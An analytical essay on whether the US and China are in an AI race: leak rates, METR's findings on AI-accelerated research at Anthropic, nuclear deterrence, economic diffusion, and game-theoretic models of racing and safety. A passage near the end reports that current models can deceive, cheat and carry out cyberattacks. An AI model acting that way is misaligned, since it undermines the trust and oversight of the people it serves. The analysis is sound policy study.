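Arbel and Tokson also concede that some technologies hardly leak. For decades, a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, and in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the tiny patterns on the most advanced chips. In both cases, a competitor needs factories, huge investment and practical skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI methods, by contrast, spread through publications, access to rivals' models and the hiring of rivals' researchers.

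This distinction is right, but AI depends on advanced chips, which depend on EUV lithography. The methods may leak within months while the machines needed to use them at full scale remain unavailable for years. American export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype but is probably years from using it commercially. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lasting lead may depend on chips, data centres and electricity, and recommend industrial policy to support them.

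### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The best reason to expect a small lead to grow is that AI might take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion, sets out the argument that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best model will improve fastest, so its lead will keep growing. People often call this recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive. Anthropic once told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

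METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on whether this has begun. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

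The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which was still mainly assisting researchers rather than working alone. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

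The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, most of these figures suggest a substantial speed-up, and Anthropic's own staff reported a dramatic one.

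A speed-up does not by itself give the leader a lasting advantage. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a Chinese developer reaches each level of ability exactly six months after an American one. The gap in ability is then the progress the American developer made in the last six months. The table gives this gap in months of progress at today's pace.

| Pace of progress | Gap now | In 6 months | In 12 months | In 18 months |
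|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Doubles once | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Doubles every six months | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Halves every six months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The Chinese developer is six months behind in every row, but how much that matters depends on the pace of progress. The lead becomes trivial if progress slows down, but if progress keeps accelerating, the leader could have half a year to use technology that its rival can hardly understand.

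Arbel and Tokson expect an outcome closer to the last row. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that self-improving AI would eventually run short of hardware and of electricity, which China can add faster. They expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. METR's findings count against the idea that this slowdown has already started, at least at Anthropic. But the findings fit a single doubling as well as repeated doubling, and only repeated doubling would produce the runaway lead that people worry about.

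The Chinese developer might also fall more than six months behind. Running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of compute, and China has much less of it. Leaders can also keep their best models private, so rivals have nothing to copy and may not know what is possible. Anthropic already does some of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that publishing the redacted details could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

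METR studied one American company, so its findings do not show whether Chinese developers are speeding up as well. They probably are to some extent, because they can use capable coding models too. Chinese public models still trailed American ones by only about six to nine months in late 2026, so there is no clear sign yet that China is falling far behind. But the argument for a lasting American lead is much stronger than it was when Arbel and Tokson wrote in May.

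### Does the winner keep the prize?

Leaders in the AI model market have not stayed ahead for long. Meta's Llama was the standard choice for developers who wanted an open-weight model until Alibaba's Qwen overtook it. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few network effects. Unlike a social network, a chatbot does not become much more useful as more people use it, so its users can leave more easily. Customers also care about price, speed and reliability, so they do not always choose the most capable model.

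Hardware suppliers have been better at keeping their customers. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By one estimate that Chan cites, Chinese suppliers had taken nearly 41% by 2025, but American export controls had helped them by keeping Nvidia's best products out of China. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term.

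History suggests that adopting a technology can bring a more lasting advantage than inventing it. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, Europe's share was 62% and China's was 6%. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses these figures to argue that early adopters of AI could gain substantial economic and military power. Europe's advantage lasted for generations, although it didn't depend on a single invention or on reaching a finish line first. If AI is similar, China's emphasis on adoption is a sensible way to compete, and a country that adopts AI slowly could fall far behind even if no rival beats it to AGI.

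### Is it an arms race?

Scharre, a defence analyst, does not think the US and China are in an AI arms race. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology with some military uses, not a weapon like a missile or a tank, though he accepts that countries may be in a technology race to adopt it. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's test for an arms race, which requires two or more rivals to be increasing their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace considered growth of 4% to 5% a year, after inflation, normal, whereas in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%.

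By that test, military AI was nowhere near an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private companies invested far more, but mostly in things other than weapons.

American military spending on AI has since grown quickly. The Pentagon's AI requests, which evidently cover fewer programmes than Bloomberg's estimate, rose by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including drones, but that was only a little over 1% of a defence budget of about $1 trillion.

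China does not publish how much it spends on military AI. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that China's new Five-Year Plan prioritises what the PLA calls "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned systems and networked information. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Its real spending is probably higher than the official figure.

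US defence spending could grow fast enough to pass Wallace's threshold. In January 2026 Trump called for a $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, about 50% more than the year before. But Wallace's test requires abnormal growth on both sides, and a budget of that size would pay for ships, missiles and much else besides AI. Scharre's conclusion therefore still looks right, although the case for it is less clear than in 2021.

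The most dangerous kind of military competition might also not show up in total spending, because it would cost very little compared with a fleet of battleships. Scharre worries about an arms race in speed, where each side lets machines make more decisions because it fears that the other side's machines will act first. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy chief, asked how the United States should respond if a rival's fully automated weapons made decisions faster than its own, even if those decisions were bad. Some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to follow. If both sides automated in this way, neither would gain much, and both could lose control of a war.

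### Which parts resemble a race?

The competition between the leading AI companies to automate their own research comes closest to a race. They have much the same goal, and the first to reach it might keep a large advantage. However, most of these companies are American.

China's chip effort, which Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like", also has a definite goal: to make what the United States and its allies can already make. It is really a chase, because the United States and its allies keep advancing too. Automated warfare could become a race that neither country wants to win, since each might speed up only to avoid being slower than the other.

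Most of the rest is economic competition, which has no finish line and in which both countries can do well. This includes most smart-city technology. For example, a city in Ohio with traffic lights that respond to congestion is no worse off because Hangzhou had them first.

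## Why do some argue that the United States must stay ahead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should lead in AI, though it warns that the word "race" wrongly implies that one side will conclusively win. It says that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. The current gap is probably six to nine months.

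The arguments for keeping a US lead are military, economic and political. They rest on different premises, so it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

### Could an AI lead decide a war?

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligent AI could do decades of military research in a few years.
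2. An army with technology that far ahead will usually crush its opponent, even without a larger force.
3. This would be true even if the opponent had nuclear weapons.
4. China might use such an advantage if it had one.

If all four are true, whoever leads in superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and coming second is intolerable.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees, and in a June 2026 essay he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second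 World War.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is not evidence for or against the third premise. The United States and China deter each other because each could probably still destroy some of the other's cities after a surprise attack. To end that deterrence, AI would have to take this ability away. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a podcast interview with two Carnegie Endowment researchers, discusses three ways it might: finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that command them, or shooting down its missiles.

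The political scientist James Fearon argues that none of these would work reliably, even with superintelligence. His chapter appears in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

Start with submarines, which are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to locate even the quietest ones, and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage other weapons. Fearon replies that the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, without ever having tested the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is:

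0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

With a 99.9% success rate per target, the chance of destroying every target rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five risk that something survives. The attacker would also have to guess its success rate. The defender could add decoys or move submarines into inland waters such as Lake Superior, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

Missile defence has a similar problem. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had been nuclear, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. He also imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which would be a much better defence. But Fearon points out that the attacker could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or not use missiles at all. Russia has developed Poseidon,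 a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. A desperate government could also smuggle in small bombs along drug-trafficking routes.

Cyberattacks are the most worrying possibility, because a single break-in might disable many weapons at once. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks much more thoroughly. He adds that the victim could eventually repair a disabled command system, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), suggests that AI might instead manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that deterrence may survive such attacks, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

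Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our top five problems. He also thinks that if we imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, racing to build it makes no sense, since nobody could trust their own government with it.

Fearon argues convincingly that a disarming strike would be unreliable. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If the main fear is losing the American deterrent, better-hidden weapons and isolated command systems would help whether or not the United States had the best AI.

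Fearon accepts that in a smaller war, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country might also gain a large, if temporary, advantage if its AI could find intruders in its own networks while crippling the enemy's. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, but defenders would need time to adapt.

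There is already some evidence that a few months' lead matters in hacking. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, and that month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built the model first, Chinese state hackers might have found such flaws before anyone fixed them. This is a good reason not to fall behind, though such an advantage falls far short of world domination.

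Trying to get far ahead could also start the war it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack, even if no such strike would work. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced American chips, if it thought American companies were nearing AGI.

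Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes would initially be "tremendous". He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it has clearly won. But China would have the strongest reason to attack just before that point, while it could still change the outcome.

### Does the leader get rich?

The economic argument is that AI will greatly speed up economic growth, that the leading country will capture most of the gains, and that every other country will depend on its supply chain. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and Amodei has suggested that 10% to 20% may be possible.

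Growth that fast would give a country a large lead if no other country had it. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and AI lets one grow by 15% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years the first is three times as large. But if the second country gets the same technology one year later and then also grows by 15% a year, the first ends up only about 12% larger. So the argument depends mainly on whether the leader can keep the gains to itself.

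The quick turnover among leading models suggests that keeping a lead is hard. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Google seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He uses this example to warn that China could catch up too, but it also suggests that being first did not secure the market for OpenAI.

The American lead in chips, while it lasts, gives Washington a lot of influence over who can build large data centres. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of AI computing power at just 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the United States also depends on Chinese supplies. Triolo notes that Beijing retaliated against American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and he puts the cost of the American controls to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars.

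Some advocates worry less about who has the best model than about Chinese companies using and selling AI more widely. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the US Commerce Department in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that mass adoption of AI, combined with unfair trade practices, could give Chinese firms an even greater advantage over American ones. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns the spread of AI rather than its invention.

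The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the most developed theory of why diffusion matters. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it adopts a general-purpose technology, rather than on dominating a few new industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes Daniel Drezner's description of the older view, in which great powers gain a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (Wellisz 2024), summarises Ding's claim as being that long-run growth comes from many sectors becoming more productive.

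A general-purpose technology takes decades to bring economic benefits, because firms have to reorganise around it and need plenty of ordinary engineers who can adapt it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, which had a broad supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States spread computing more widely and Japan never overtook it.

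Ding's theory is a useful corrective, but it rests on only three industrial revolutions. The United States also had a large population and abundant natural resources, so it is hard to say how much machine tools contributed to its rise. The best reply to the theory is that AI might spread much faster than electricity did, because AI could do some of the adapting itself. A country without access to the best models might then fall behind in adoption as well. Running models for millions of users takes a lot of compute, so an advantage in chips also helps with adoption.

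For now, though, AI adoption looks much as Ding would expect. A better model would not have helped the small Chinese hospitals that lacked the data to use DeepSeek.

Brandon Kirk Williams, then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, makes probably the most defensible version of the economic argument. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) accepts Ding's description of AI as a general-purpose technology but still thinks that the United States must "run faster". He expects both first movers and adopters to gain, so he wants quick adoption in government and the wider economy, more data centres, and limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

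Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but it admits that China could win with slightly weaker models. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China's companies and government use AI more effectively and sell it cheaply abroad. If that scenario is realistic, better models alone would not keep the United States from losing.

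### What would a Chinese lead do to freedom?

The political argument is that the leading country will shape how the world uses AI, and that a Chinese lead would mean more surveillance and repression. This argument combines claims about repression inside China, Chinese influence abroad, and Chinese domination of other countries, and the evidence for these claims differs a lot.

Repression inside China is the most plausible danger. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and Amodei argues that people sometimes refuse to be as cruel as their rulers would like. Powerful AI could remove this limit. It might read everybody's messages and list those who disagree with the government, including people who have never said so. Aschenbrenner adds that robot police would never join a coup or a rebellion, which could make a dictatorship permanent. This would be a huge change from Xinjiang, where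 surveillance depended on large numbers of officials.

However, an American lead would not necessarily prevent any of this. China could use a model that was a year or two old, just as it used fairly simple software in Xinjiang. Amodei himself says that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China". Restricting chips might do more, because analysing a billion people's conversations would take enormous computing power. That is an argument for export controls, but it would apply even if no American company was trying to build a better model.

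Anthropic argues that the countries that build the best AI will shape the rules and norms for using it. This may be true of the models themselves, since developers decide what their products refuse to do, but it is less convincing for surveillance. Chinese exports probably help existing autocrats, but buyers usually want the technology already and care about the price. An American lead in AI models would not stop a government from wanting cheap cameras to watch its opponents. Such a government might buy from the United States and its allies if they offered a good alternative, but this would only help if they were stricter about how customers used it.

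Domination is the worst of these outcomes and probably the least likely. Amodei fears that a country with far better AI could impose a "global totalitarian dictatorship". To do this, China would need a military advantage that Fearon doubts it could gain, at least over countries with nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be more vulnerable. Amodei replies that a government might take over other countries with surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no obvious moment for a nuclear response. This is hard to rule out, but how it would work is unclear.

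The argument also depends on China wanting to dominate other countries. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Communist Party's intentions. He relies on its record in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and elsewhere, and on its threats against Taiwan. That record is a very good reason to worry about Taiwan, but it is weaker evidence of a plan to rule the world.

### Could an American lead be dangerous too?

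A democratic government could also misuse powerful AI, as could the company that built it. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one.

Amodei reasons about democracies much as he does about China. If a few people can run a drone army, they no longer need the cooperation of soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Existing law may not help much. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and could then use AI to work out who was loyal. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, stopping the government from buying Americans' data in bulk, and perhaps giving a court or a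 legal panel an "off switch".

Aschenbrenner says less about such checks. He supports democracy because it lets people correct mistakes, and he expects that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush dissent. But he largely trusts the American constitutional tradition to prevent this. A constitution written in the eighteenth century may not be enough, especially if AI removes the need for many of the people who enforce it.

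A Chinese lead could still do harm, because the Party faces few checks even now, while Americans have courts, elections and a free press. But the objection weakens the case for making the American lead as large as possible. The further ahead the United States gets, the less any other country can do if an American president or company abuses the technology, and Congress has not passed most of the safeguards that Amodei wants.

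Buchanan and Collins (2026) give this problem more prominence in *The Bitter Struggle* than most advocates do. Both worked in the White House, where Ben Buchanan was President Biden's special adviser on AI. They argue that democracies must not lose the contest, but that how they win may matter most.

### Where the advocates disagree

The advocates disagree about how long the contest will last. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months or years around the arrival of superintelligence could settle it, and Anthropic considers the policy decisions of 2026 critical. Williams expects decades of rivalry. This affects what they want from export controls. Amodei wants to deny China chips during what he considers the critical few years, whereas Williams expects Huawei's chips to catch up "soon enough" and sees the controls mainly as a way to impose costs and delays.

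They also disagree about regulation. Williams warns against "undue regulation that exaggerates AI’s risks". Buchanan wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Aschenbrenner would use part of a two-year lead in a similar way.

Amodei's disagreement with the White House is sharper. He says that selling chips to China so that the world runs on American technology is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He and his company want to export American AI, but mainly to countries that might join a coalition of democracies.

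He had proposed this coalition in 2024, calling it an "entente". By June 2026 he had added that members would have to reject AI-powered repression, adopt safeguards against it at home, and help defend one another.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma. Amodei would let any country join the coalition if it met the coalition's standards. But those standards rule out much of how the Communist Party governs, so Beijing would have good reason to see the plan as hostile.

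Aschenbrenner would ask much less of China than Amodei would. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, but once the United States had clearly won, he would have it promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Amodei wants an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism and thinks some forms of mass surveillance should count as crimes against humanity. Aschenbrenner's deal is more likely to appeal to Beijing, but it would leave the Party free to keep repressing its own people.

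## Does racing make AI less safe?

Racing probably makes AI less safe, because a developer that spends time on testing and safeguards risks falling behind. A large lead should ease that pressure, which is one of the main arguments for keeping the United States ahead. But where AI companies appear to have hurried their testing, they were mostly worried about other American companies, and a lead over China does not reduce that domestic competition.

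### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of how racing affects AI safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

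A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are only two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but if it is too careful, the second team can overtake it by being less careful. To do that, the second team has to set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it holds back instead, the leader wins and the second team can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

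s − Δ = s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s = Δ/e, the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full answer is s = min(1, Δ/e), the smaller of the two.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

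The leader in the first row can't do better. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could expect 0.35 from holding back and 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The two options are worth the same, 0.2 each, only when the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4.

A larger lead or less enmity therefore makes the outcome safer. Safety depends only on the ratio of the two, so halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The relevant enmity is the second team's. If the United States leads, the risk depends on how badly Beijing would take an American victory. A policy that doubled the American lead but also made Beijing twice as afraid of losing would make the outcome no safer, as the first and third rows show.

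Both teams would gain from a pact to choose complete safety. In the first example, the leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the second team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the second team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, so the leader would need a way to check that its rival was keeping the pact.

Surprisingly, the model also shows that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% if all capabilities are public and 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A leader that sees a rival just behind it has to cut safety almost to nothing, whereas a team that doesn't know any capabilities gains only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut. Adding competitors also raises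 the risk, to 83% with five teams and public capabilities.

### Which assumptions might be wrong?

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a value of Δ, or a government's fears into a value of e. The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers safety, but even that depends on some debatable assumptions.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the other, but real developers watch one another for years. The economists Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that adjust their speed as they go and found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). This suggests the opposite of the result on information, and it seems closer to real life, because a developer is unlikely to slow down in return for restraint it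 can't observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that companies see a rival's internal progress only after a delay.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they learn they are close. It also found that races are usually more dangerous the more a small lead improves the chance of victory. If AI is mostly an economic competition in which both countries can do well, that is a reason to expect less corner-cutting than in a race for a decisive strategic advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the winner's advantage can vary in size and each country can choose a moratorium. Its title suggests that a moratorium could be in a country's own interest.

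The second team in the original model only threatens to use unsafe AI. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked in *Safety Not Guaranteed* when states would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, a state that is behind may do so if it is both very hostile and capable; otherwise it waits until it has caught up. As Hatz explains, the model also suggests that safety research can backfire by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. This risk is hardly a reason to stop developing better safety methods, but it is a reason to examine how governments use them.

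Most of these models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as identical competitors, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may matter too. It also assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, however much they invest in it. In reality, a country could speed up this learning by investing more, and its companies could disagree about how dangerous the technology is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows the exact odds of disaster, so none cuts precautions because it thinks the danger is imaginary.

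Precautions do not always slow development. Customers pay for reliability, and armed forces want weapons that work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing the good influence of a company he heads, but the mechanism is plausible for precautions that take little time or money. It is less likely to work for a precaution that delays a product by six months.

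### Have competitors cut testing?

In the laboratory, people behave roughly as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's last move. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move costs money and takes a player one step forward, while an unsafe move takes the player one and a half steps forward but adds to the risk of a setback at the end. Only the winner faces that risk, so players are risking their own prize rather than everyone's safety. People responsible for a company or a country might be more careful, or under much more pressure.

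Evidence from real companies is more suggestive. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting less than a week with a new model, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, and in 2025 it attributed the shorter times to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Better tools probably explain some of the change, and a shorter test is not necessarily a worse one, but going from six months to a few days is a big drop for models that were getting more capable.

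The competitors named in the Financial Times report were Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all American. OpenAI also wrote in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That developer could be from any country. This policy resembles how the players in the experiment behaved.

A Chinese company has affected the timing of American releases at least once. After DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests as a result.

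People inside and outside the industry mostly blame commercial rivalry. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees and describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. Karpf adds that Amodei's company was winning that race, which is a reason to be wary of letting it set the rules, though it doesn't cast doubt on the diagnosis.

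Rivalry may not be the only reason AI developers rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates competition from two other motives. Developers prefer to get benefits sooner, and they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Those motives could lead even a company with no competitors to move too fast.

Armed forces have skipped tests, though the best-documented cases involve neither AI nor China. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. The F-35 programme took 25 years to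 deliver an operational aircraft, yet it still put the fighter into production before its first test flight.

Scharre worries that talk of an AI arms race will add to this kind of pressure. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office by about half, but it said the aim was to save money and reduce bureaucracy. Any decision to skip tests of a military AI system because of China would probably be secret, so the lack of strong public evidence for such decisions is not very reassuring.

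### Does a lead buy time?

Advocates of an American lead accept that close races are dangerous and conclude that the United States should get further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. Ben Buchanan's plan to turn a lead over China into extra safety rests on the same idea. Their reasoning agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a larger lead (Δ) allows a higher level of safety (s).

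Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the most detailed account of how researchers could use the time gained by slowing down. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed uses for the time, including aligning models with human values, working out what happens inside them, and testing them for longer.

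But Amodei also says that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep up a constant pace. If the Americans stop, China catches up in eight months. If they work at half speed, the lead lasts 16 months, in which they make eight months' worth of progress. Either way, they gain eight months compared with working at full speed.

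The US lead is probably six to nine months, so American developers could not slow down for the year or two that Amodei wants without losing it. Either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too, and he proposes to work on both, through tighter chip controls and eventually some coordination with Beijing. There may be a little more time than this suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down if the Americans did. But leaks could shorten the lead. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even very tight security would leave little time for last-minute safety work.

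Qian has a more basic objection. People in Washington kept telling her that the United States should get further ahead first and could then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about even while Chinese models stay months behind. If no lead ever counts as enough, people can always use the need to get ahead first as an argument against regulating the speed of AI.

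In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lead is large enough once Δ equals e. Beyond that point, the leader is already completely safe, so a larger lead adds no safety. Nobody can measure that point, but the idea shows that "as large as possible" is a goal for winning and not for safety. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* suggests that when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is very far ahead presumably sees little need for a bargain.

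Trying to widen the US lead could also make China more hostile. China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chip controls could still make the world safer if the benefit of a wider lead outweighed the danger of making Beijing more afraid of losing. Advocates of the controls rarely discuss this trade-off.

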